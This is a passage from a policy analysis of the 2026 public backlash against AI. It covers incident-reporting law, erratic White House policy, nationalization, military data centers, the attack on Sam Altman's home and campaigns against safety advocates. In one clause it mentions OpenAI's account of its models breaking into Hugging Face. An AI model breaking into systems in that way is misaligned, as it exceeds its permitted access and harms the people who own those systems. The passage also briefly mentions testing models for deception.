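A law can change this calculation by making it less damaging to admit mistakes. American pilots who report a mistake to a confidential NASA program within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the act was deliberate or criminal. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. California's SB 53 takes a partly similar approach. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public gets only an anonymized yearly summary, so the law gives up some public disclosure to get more disclosure to officials.

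SB 53 does less to deter hiding, because its penalties stop at $1 million per violation. If an admission would cost $100 million, disclosure is cheaper under the formula only when the chance of exposure is above 99%. The law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may matter more, since it raises that chance.

Liability for whatever a company admits discourages openness. If a developer's own safety tests become the main proof in court that it knew of a danger, its lawyers will advise it to run fewer tests or write less down. American courts already limit a similar problem by not allowing repairs made after an accident to be used as proof of negligence. A similar rule for AI could keep incident reports out of court while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then avoid liability for its carelessness by reporting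 it.

Outlawing a capability can punish openness even more severely. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a company that published evidence that its model could automate AI research would be admitting to a crime. Such a ban needs inspectors who can find these models without the company's help, or a period in which developers can declare them and shut them down without prosecution.

Voluntary disclosure exposes only the companies that choose it, as Anthropic found. Requiring every large developer to disclose removes that disadvantage, and the law can still protect trade secrets. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated a similar right to describe what was missing, but only for its own study. Amodei proposes giving evaluators permanent access, which would make them less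 dependent on what a company chose to report, provided the company couldn't remove them for what they found.

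## Erratic policy, nationalization and security-driven acceleration

Some government reactions to public anger could make catastrophe more likely. A government might change its rules so often that nobody can prepare for them. It might take control of the leading developers, which would put the strongest AI systems in the hands of whoever runs the state. Or it might declare AI a matter of national survival and build faster, over local objections. The United States did some of each in 2026, but public anger was often not the main reason.

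### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to block state regulation of AI without waiting for Congress to act. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It gives the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most burdensome laws, and states with laws on that list lose access to part of a federal broadband program. Other agencies must consider withholding grants from states unless they agree not to enforce such laws.

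A president can't cancel a state law without authority from Congress. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that Trump had done so. Trump's order mainly threatened states with lawsuits and lost money, and the threat seems to have failed. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

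The order's exceptions matter more for catastrophic risk. It told officials drafting a federal law to override state AI laws to exempt state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. But it also told the Commerce Department to list state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. The order therefore exempted laws that address the most common complaints about AI and put at risk laws like SB 53, which requires developers in California to report critical safety incidents.

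### The partial turn of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations for a national AI law. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they covered harm to children, scams, and faster data center construction combined with protection from higher energy rates. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that protecting children had not been a core part of the administration's AI strategy. It suggests that the White House was either responding to a bipartisan concern or making its plan to override state laws easier to accept. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay hostile to the industry, attributes the move to discontent with tech billionaires before the midterms.

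The White House still wanted to override many state laws. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that the recommendations would let states enforce zoning rules and laws against fraud, but CSET notes that states could no longer regulate AI development. States also could not hold a developer liable when someone else used its model to break the law. The only recommendation on the dangers of frontier models was that agencies should understand and plan for possible national security concerns.

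In effect, the White House offered concessions on children and electricity bills in exchange for removing the state laws most relevant to misuse and loss of control. Congress didn't accept, but if it had, public anger would have helped to pass a law that made catastrophe more likely. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a milder version that would override state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked the speaker to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards.

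### How quickly the White House changed direction

The sharpest changes came in June. At the start of the month, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Compliance was voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to block a launch. Before officials had implemented the order, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from releasing new models. It then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

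PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that officials partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's most advanced model in late June but kept blocking another, Fable 5, without explaining why. In July, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's version of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

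The mood had changed again by September 29, when Trump met AI executives at the White House. Basu (2026) says in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms of the resulting accord were to press ahead, project optimism and let the companies police themselves. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

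| Date | What the administration did | Rules for developers | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Ordered lawsuits against state AI laws | Looser | Industry complaints about differing state laws |
| March 2026 | Added children and energy rates to its plan to override state laws | Mixed | Public anger before the midterms |
| Early June | Asked to assess new models before release | Slightly tighter | Models that could find security flaws |
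| Mid-June | Stopped Anthropic from releasing new models | Much tighter | The same models, and hostility to Anthropic |
| Late June | Eased some controls on Anthropic and restricted GPT-5.6 | Mixed | New models |
| September | Accepted a voluntary accord and renamed AI | Looser | Calls to slow AI down |
| November | Required licenses for renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | Tighter for chip owners | A scandal over chip sales to China |

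Public anger is the most likely trigger for only one of these seven changes. It may have contributed to the renaming, since Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico linking it to "calls to rein in its development." But the loudest of those calls that month came from the heads of the AI companies. The same president made all seven changes within a year, so a change of government doesn't explain them either. Only the chip rule came after the November elections, and it had a different trigger.

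Some policy changes had nothing to do with the public or with safety. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought the administration's priority in June was "taking down Anthropic," according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026). The November chip rule followed reports that US intelligence officials suspected a former executive at one of Nvidia's big customers of working for China. The administration had agreed only 11 months earlier to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

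### How erratic rules could raise the risk

Companies prepare for a rule only if they expect it to last. Suppose a new rule requires developers to protect their models against foreign spies, which would cost a company $120 million. Companies that don't comply are fined $50 million a year for four years from 2028, a total of $200 million. If there is a 50% chance that the next president repeals the rule after the first fine, a company that ignores it expects to pay $125 million, so complying is only $5 million cheaper. If the chance of repeal is 60%, the expected fines fall to $110 million, and the company can expect to save $10 million by ignoring the rule.

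Sudden rules also tend to be arbitrary. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks of AI for so long that they hadn't hired the experts needed to judge a model. Khan called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" that had nearly halted new releases. PYMNTS reports that industry representatives were wary of asking the White House for clarity because it might respond with more controls. A president who can block one company's product without giving a reason can demand favors from every company, which makes a seizure of power easier.

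Khan's description suggests that the June measures slowed releases more than voters had. But they covered releases, not use inside the companies, so they probably did little to prevent loss of control. They may have reduced misuse, since the models were unusually good at finding security flaws. They also showed that the government can stop a release within days. If Congress turned that power into a law with published criteria and trained staff, the episode would have lowered the risk in the long run.

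Congress is unlikely to do so soon. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law. The threat could equally produce no law, in which case the president would keep governing AI by executive order while the states passed their own rules. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November.

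The new majorities may be divided, since some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special AI panel that would take work away from their own committees. The majorities are more likely to hold investigations. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises clients to prepare for inquiries and to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments." If companies follow this sensible legal advice, critics could have fewer promises to cite against them.

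### A movement to ban AI

*Artificial Debates*, a blog that applies social science to AI, predicts a more extreme outcome than a series of reversals, in which an opportunistic politician builds a professional movement on anti-AI feeling and demands a ban on the technology. Simple demands spread more easily than careful ones, and many voters seem ready to hear this one. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, two groups that make up 45% of the population were overwhelmingly worried about AI. In one of them, 97% were concerned and less than 1% were excited. The blog adds that AI companies have courted decision-makers but never made a public case for their product, so nobody has a good answer to why anyone is building it.

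Many people are worried, judging by these numbers, but worried people don't necessarily want a ban, and still fewer would join a movement for one. It is unclear how much AI sways American voters. Only 6% put it among their top two issues in a June 2026 poll, but more than half said in NBC's exit poll that November that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their vote. The two main parties adopted the most popular demand, limits on data centers, before an outsider could build a movement around it. A new party would find it easier to compete in Britain, where smaller parties already win a large share of the vote.

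Prohibition, under which the United States banned alcohol sales for 13 years, suggests two ways that a radical movement could backfire. The movement might ban visible products, such as chatbots and AI-generated videos, while companies continued their research. Or it might ban AI entirely and then lose the next few elections, letting the industry return with unused money and ideas, as in the overhang problem. But Prohibition reduced drinking for years, even though anyone could make alcohol at home. A ban on training frontier models would be easier to enforce, because training takes huge data centers. The movement would lower the risk if it demanded that kind of ban and kept winning elections long enough to fund inspectors.

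### Forms of nationalization

Nationalization means the state takes ownership or direct control of frontier AI development, in whole or in part. Governments can do this in several ways, most of which stop well short of buying a company.

| Form | What the state gains | Nearest American case |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses | A veto over releases or uses | Controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| Shareholdings | A share of profits, and sometimes votes | A stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, 2025 |
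| Compelled work | First claim on a company's products | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Outright ownership | Control of the models, staff and compute | President Truman's seizure of steel mills, 1952, which the Supreme Court struck down |

State shareholdings have the widest support. On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, that Senator Sanders wanted to go further, and that Anthropic was staying out. Sam Altman then suggested that every leading AI company give a US fund 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

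Backlash probably makes government shareholdings in AI companies more likely. They address the complaint that only the rich will gain from AI, and companies may prefer to give up a 5% stake rather than accept strict rules. Critics on different sides dislike the idea. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for backing state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists. Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control, in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth.

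A 5% stake in an AI company would add only modestly to the government's financial reason to avoid restricting AI. The 21% federal corporate tax already gives it $21 of every $100 in profit, and a 5% share of the remaining $79 is worth about $4 more. Favoritism is the greater danger. If the government owned part of OpenAI and xAI but none of Anthropic, it would gain from blocking Anthropic's models. Shareholdings would reduce catastrophic risk only if they came with something extra, such as a board seat for someone whose job was safety.

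Calls for full government ownership come mainly from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. His worries about jobs and freedom resemble those behind the backlash, but public anger alone is unlikely to bring about nationalization. The Constitution would require Congress to pay for the companies, and a president who tried to seize them without Congress would face the Supreme Court precedent against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A war or an AI disaster would be a more likely cause.

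A government may be able to direct a company without owning it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, over the scandal that led to the chip rule. Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring him back, but reinstated him on November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test of state power over a frontier developer came in February 2026. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US military but refused to let it be used for domestic surveillance or for weapons that work without human control. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies put defense orders first. On February 27, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a national security threat to the supply chain. Dispatches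 reports that the administration banned Anthropic and businesses that used its product from government contracts.

Anthropic didn't give in, but OpenAI quickly stepped forward, and Elon Musk's xAI made a deal to put its Grok models on classified systems. The government got willing suppliers without compelling anyone. One company's refusal would therefore do little to stop a seizure of power. A single nationalized developer would have no competitors to replace it, but its managers would work for the people making the demand.

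Anthropic had some protection from the administration. Dispatches argues that so many agencies and suppliers depended on Claude that the administration would eventually have to back down. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company, though in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The export controls in June showed that when one way of hurting a company stalls, a government can switch to another.

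The backlash didn't cause this dispute, and public opinion may have helped the company. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, and employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to keep similar limits. People who dislike AI surveillance have a reason to support a developer that refuses to provide it, so hostility to AI could make it harder to force developers to do work they have refused.

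### A single government project

Some writers on national security have argued for a single national project to build the most advanced AI, often modeled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would start one by 2027 or 2028, because private companies couldn't protect their models from spies or be trusted with such power. A congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project the same year, and neither he nor the commission was responding to public anger.

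Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, examined the idea of a single project in 2024 and leaned against it. They thought it would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. They saw concentration of power as the main danger, because a single project would remove the rivals and outside critics who can now check each developer. But they thought that how well a project was run mattered more than the number of projects.

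A single project could also move faster. If four equally large companies merged, they would have four times the compute of any one of them, which would make research about 1.7 times as productive under the AI Futures Model. The project could use that advantage to run safety tests and still match the speed of today's leading company. But a government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to use it to go faster.

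The effect of nationalization on security is uncertain. A military project could vet its staff more strictly and guard its computers better than a company does. But it would also be the world's most valuable target, and spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that China would see such a project as a threat and might sabotage it, since its data centers would be too large to hide. Secrecy would also keep out the independent evaluators and journalists who found problems at private companies in 2026.

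A single project would reduce the risk only if it had a large enough lead to wait, and oversight by courts, legislators and outside inspectors who could see the models. A government that nationalized AI companies during a panic would probably have neither.

### Building on federal land

A government can also respond to domestic opposition by calling AI a matter of national survival and exempting AI construction from local objections. Trump's December 2025 order already described "a race with adversaries for supremacy." By autumn 2026, the administration was using federal land in ways that local opponents could do little to stop.

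In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data center on public lands. The agency changed an existing permit without a comment period or a new environmental review, according to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026). Groetzinger, who works for a conservation group that opposes the practice, warns that the shortcut could hurt the industry later. San Diego's city government was considering a ban on data centers but would have had almost no power to stop one on a Navy site, according to *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026). *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (WHRO, 2026) describes a similar conflict near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, where a planned site includes a recreation area that military families use.

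The largest offer came in late November, when the Army invited companies to lease land on nine bases for 25 years. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army will consider power plants with or without data centers, but will reject data centers without their own power supply. One of the nine bases is Fort Hood in Texas, where Governor Abbott has stopped new data centers from joining the grid. A data center there that made its own electricity would avoid both the local zoning board and the governor's pause.

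These projects could undo part of the delay that opponents have won. If federal sites replaced half of the compute that the new governors could block, the delay would shrink from about six months to about two and a half. The Army sites won't help soon, though, because companies have until January 18, 2027, to submit proposals and would then have to build power plants.

*Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published in the left-wing magazine In These Times, argues that the administration and big technology companies use "national security" to push unpopular data centers past their opponents. The timing supports this only in part. President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers in January 2025, when organized opposition was still small, and Trump continued the policy that July. The main motives were competition with China and a shortage of electricity. Economic worries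 add to them, because AI investment is about 2% of US output, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by VandeHei and Allen. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the midterms. The backlash probably didn't start the use of federal land, but it makes that land more valuable to companies that towns have turned away.

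Overriding residents can also create more opponents. Shortly before the Army published its offer, Veterans for Public Lands, a nonpartisan group founded by former service members to protect places such as national parks, called for a pause on data centers on public land (Kime 2026, *Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push*). Officials will find it hard to accuse these veterans of not caring about national security.

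A faster building program raises the risk of catastrophe mainly by giving companies more compute before anyone knows how to control what they train with it. The risk would be greater if the security argument were applied to models as well as buildings, for example to let a company classify its safety tests because it worked on a base. But as a landlord, the federal government also has power that a town lacks. It could use the lease to require a company that trains models on an Army base to admit outside evaluators, report incidents and reserve part of its compute for safety research. It could also guard the models better there than in a commercial building.

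## When public anger turns on AI safety researchers and advocates

Letting outside evaluators into an Army base, or into any AI company, helps only if officials believe the evaluators' reports. Some of the anger about AI is now directed at those evaluators and at other people who try to make AI safe. Some of that anger is fair criticism, and some is scapegoating, which here means blaming people for a harm or danger they did not cause.

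Opponents of AI often see safety people as part of the industry. They have some reason to, because people who feared AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies employ safety researchers. In a survey of 17 safety experts that Transformer describes, METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Supporters of AI see safety people as the source of the fear that threatens their projects.

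Much of AI safety's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. A former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil," while Silicon Valley places them close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, a longtime critic of big business. Most other people don't know who they are, so the blame has come mainly from officials, investors and commentators. Public alarm still matters because it gives opponents of regulation a reason to discredit whoever is raising the alarm.

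### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security guards, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

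The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) alleges that video shows him at both places, and that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in three parts. One part said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Another discussed "our impending extinction." The last was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

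Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports. In July his public defender said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and called the prosecution's account a "false narrative," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

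The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes six long posts published under the suspect's name on the newsletter site Substack between January and March. One, "A Eulogy for Man," blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for building something that would conquer humanity, and praised a warrior willing to kill for ideas. After the arrest, an FBI official said investigators still had work to do on the account.

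He had also posted on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, attended no events and had no role in the group. On December 3, 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator judged the message ambiguous and warned him. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that favors civil disobedience, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Moderators said yes, and he stopped posting there.

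PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting the suspect's messages, as the group does whenever it bans someone, but stopped after realizing that investigators might need them.

People were still quick to assign blame for the attempted firebombing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "the doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI will probably destroy humanity, to look at "what they have helped incite." The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blamed the whole movement. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticized "incendiary rhetoric" without naming a side. Altman linked the attack to a critical magazine profile but wrote that fear about AI was justified.

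Nothing published supports the accusation that safety advocates encouraged the attack. The weaker accusation, that their warnings gave a disturbed young man a reason for it, is probably partly true if he wrote the document. But activists weren't the only people giving such warnings. Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Tech Policy Press makes a similar argument about Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," who justified nearly 20 years of bombings by saying technology would bring disaster. Transformer counters that decades of dire warnings about climate change haven't led to much violence against oil executives. That comparison may be too reassuring,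 because warnings about AI focus on a few companies and a deadline of a few years, so a frightened person could think that stopping one executive would matter.

Other violence that season had different origins, as far as anyone knows.

| Date | Incident | Known link to safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Callers told police that a man was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices | He had co-founded Stop AI |
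| April 6, 2026 | 13 shots hit the home of an Indianapolis councilman who backed a data center, and someone left a note reading "No Data Centers" | None |
| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home | The suspect had posted in two public forums |
| April 12, 2026 | Police arrested two people over a reported shooting at Altman's home, then released them while they investigated | None |

The November case is more awkward for the movement because it involved a founder. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, says she had earlier expelled him and his co-founder for wanting to break the law. But the Indianapolis note suggests that violence can occur without extinction warnings. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers.

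The people who cheered the attack on Altman were mostly outside the safety field too. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* contrasts the field's condemnations with reactions on Instagram. According to Transformer, one user there asked where to contribute to a bail fund. The blame for the attack fell on groups that had condemned it.

The attack took time and attention from those groups. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the suspect when the plane landed. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

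PauseAI and Sizemore both argue that organized protest makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something else to do. The suspect's case is poor evidence for this, since he found two such groups and allegedly turned to violence anyway. But one failure doesn't refute the argument, because people the groups did restrain don't make the news.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes him as writing that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before it vested.

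Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He added that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people in the industry had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that broke out as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The posts had 173 million views by September 25, and more than two dozen members of Congress called for action.

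The effect on voters seems to have been large but is hard to measure. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling from Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, which suggests that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year. But in June only 6% of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues, so even if that share had doubled, it would have been only about one voter in eight.

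Critics of the safety movement responded within days. The researcher Parker Thayer noticed that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the posts in the first minutes, and called the episode the start of a well-funded operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer also found it suspicious that the episode came so soon after the announcement of Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called it a "psy op." The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called it "an op" but argued that people should still take the concerns seriously.

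The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon belonged to the safety network before joining either company, so the public wrongly took him for a programmer whose work had convinced him that AI was dangerous. If so, the resignation is weaker evidence that something Coxon saw inside Anthropic alarmed him. Goertzel's criticism doesn't affect the claim that many people building AI think it could kill everyone, because Hubinger confirmed that. The equity Coxon gave up also counts against a financial motive.

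The White House also shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism," around the time that President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX." In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" according to the text of his statement in *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

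### Johnston's analysis of the campaign

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the criticism and published the results in Model Republic, a newsletter. Using AI tools and keyword searches on X, he collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," tying AI safety to the "woke left," criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for a long time and spiked right after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on slowing AI.

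Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry funds, such as Leading the Future. Johnston concludes that the people accusing safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign were largely running one themselves. But he also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and from a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

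Johnston is an interested party. Manifund, a charitable funding site, lists him as the founder of The Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. Jaan Tallinn, one of the two donors at the center of Thayer's accusations, gave the group $31,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project*.

Johnston looked for accounts that were attacking safety advocates, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. A sudden rise in posts doesn't show coordination either, because people who already disliked effective altruism would naturally post about it in a week when AI extinction was being widely discussed. Thayer's evidence has the same weakness, since safety advocates who follow one another would spread a resignation like Coxon's within minutes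 whether or not anyone had planned it.

Payments, shared instructions or identical wording would be better evidence in both cases. Without them, the most likely explanation is that two networks of like-minded people, each with wealthy backers, reacted quickly to the same event. Johnston shows more convincingly that officials and industry groups took a large part in the campaign, which they did under their own names.

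### What the critics get right

Safety groups do receive large donations, and some of their donors have a stake in the industry. The funder Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He and Skype co-founder Tallinn are investors in Anthropic. According to Ough, they would say they invested to help steer a company that presents itself as a more virtuous alternative to OpenAI.

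The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the institute had also funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and that its website said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Viewers can't always tell that a video was funded this way. The industry also spends heavily. Transformer reported this spring that the industry-backed group Leading the Future had disclosed raising more than $75 million.

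Funding can explain why a group exists and how loudly it speaks, but it doesn't make the group's warnings false. The donors' stake in Anthropic gives them mixed incentives, since a strict law could protect the company or cut its profits. Safety groups would still be easier to trust if they disclosed such ties before critics did.

Duncan's criticism is mainly about judgment. He describes a scene in which people share friends, funders and romantic partners, and in which nearly 500 of them gathered in Berkeley in December 2025 for a ceremony about the possible end of humanity. Some worked for organizations that build AI or try to contain it. If members of this scene formed their estimates of the danger by talking to each other, twenty similar estimates are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones. That is a good reason to discount their estimates, but not evidence that others can check,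 such as OpenAI's account of how its models broke into Hugging Face.

Some of the rhetoric was also violent. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman, the advocate who recommends taking "side roads" to extinction risk, as director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later over podcast clips in which he had said that people's "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down." Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk. The group said that such statements did not reflect its values.

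Nobody has shown that the man accused of attacking Altman ever heard the clip. But prosecutors say he did threaten to burn down an AI company, and Sherman's meaning wouldn't have been obvious to a listener in a bad state of mind. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the safety community for the attack. But he said that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that the community had to work actively to prevent this.

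Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against lumping people who want to destroy technology together with people who want to regulate or pause it. Critics can fairly cite Sherman's words, the donors' investments or the November threat, but they are scapegoating if they use these to blame an evaluator or a peaceful protester who had nothing to do with them.

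### Lost expertise and silence

Few people know how to test whether a model is deceiving its examiners, and many of them came through the networks that critics now attack. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* lists Paul Christiano, head of safety at CAISI, the government's testing center, among the influential participants in LessWrong, an online forum central to those networks. If an administration that wants "Americanism, not effective altruism" applied that slogan to hiring, it would exclude many of the people best able to run its tests.

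There is no good evidence that public anger has turned on AI safety researchers and advocates. The government lacked experts when it began restricting models in June, but Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed officials who had long dismissed the risks. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February over military uses of Claude, and Hegseth's attack on effective altruism mostly served to justify the decision. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, but neither side blamed public hostility.

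Scapegoating has probably silenced some people. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested that certain safety groups were acting in their own interest or for hidden billionaires. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate them, and that many nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

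The most prominent people have kept speaking. After the campaign began in September 2026, the heads of the largest developers called for a slower pace, employees kept criticizing their companies, and METR published its findings about Anthropic. But well-known insiders are secure enough to speak, and the silence is likely to be worst among people whose choices are hardest to see. For example, a young engineer who wants a security clearance may decide not to apply to a safety group, and nobody would count that decision.

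### Distrust of evaluators

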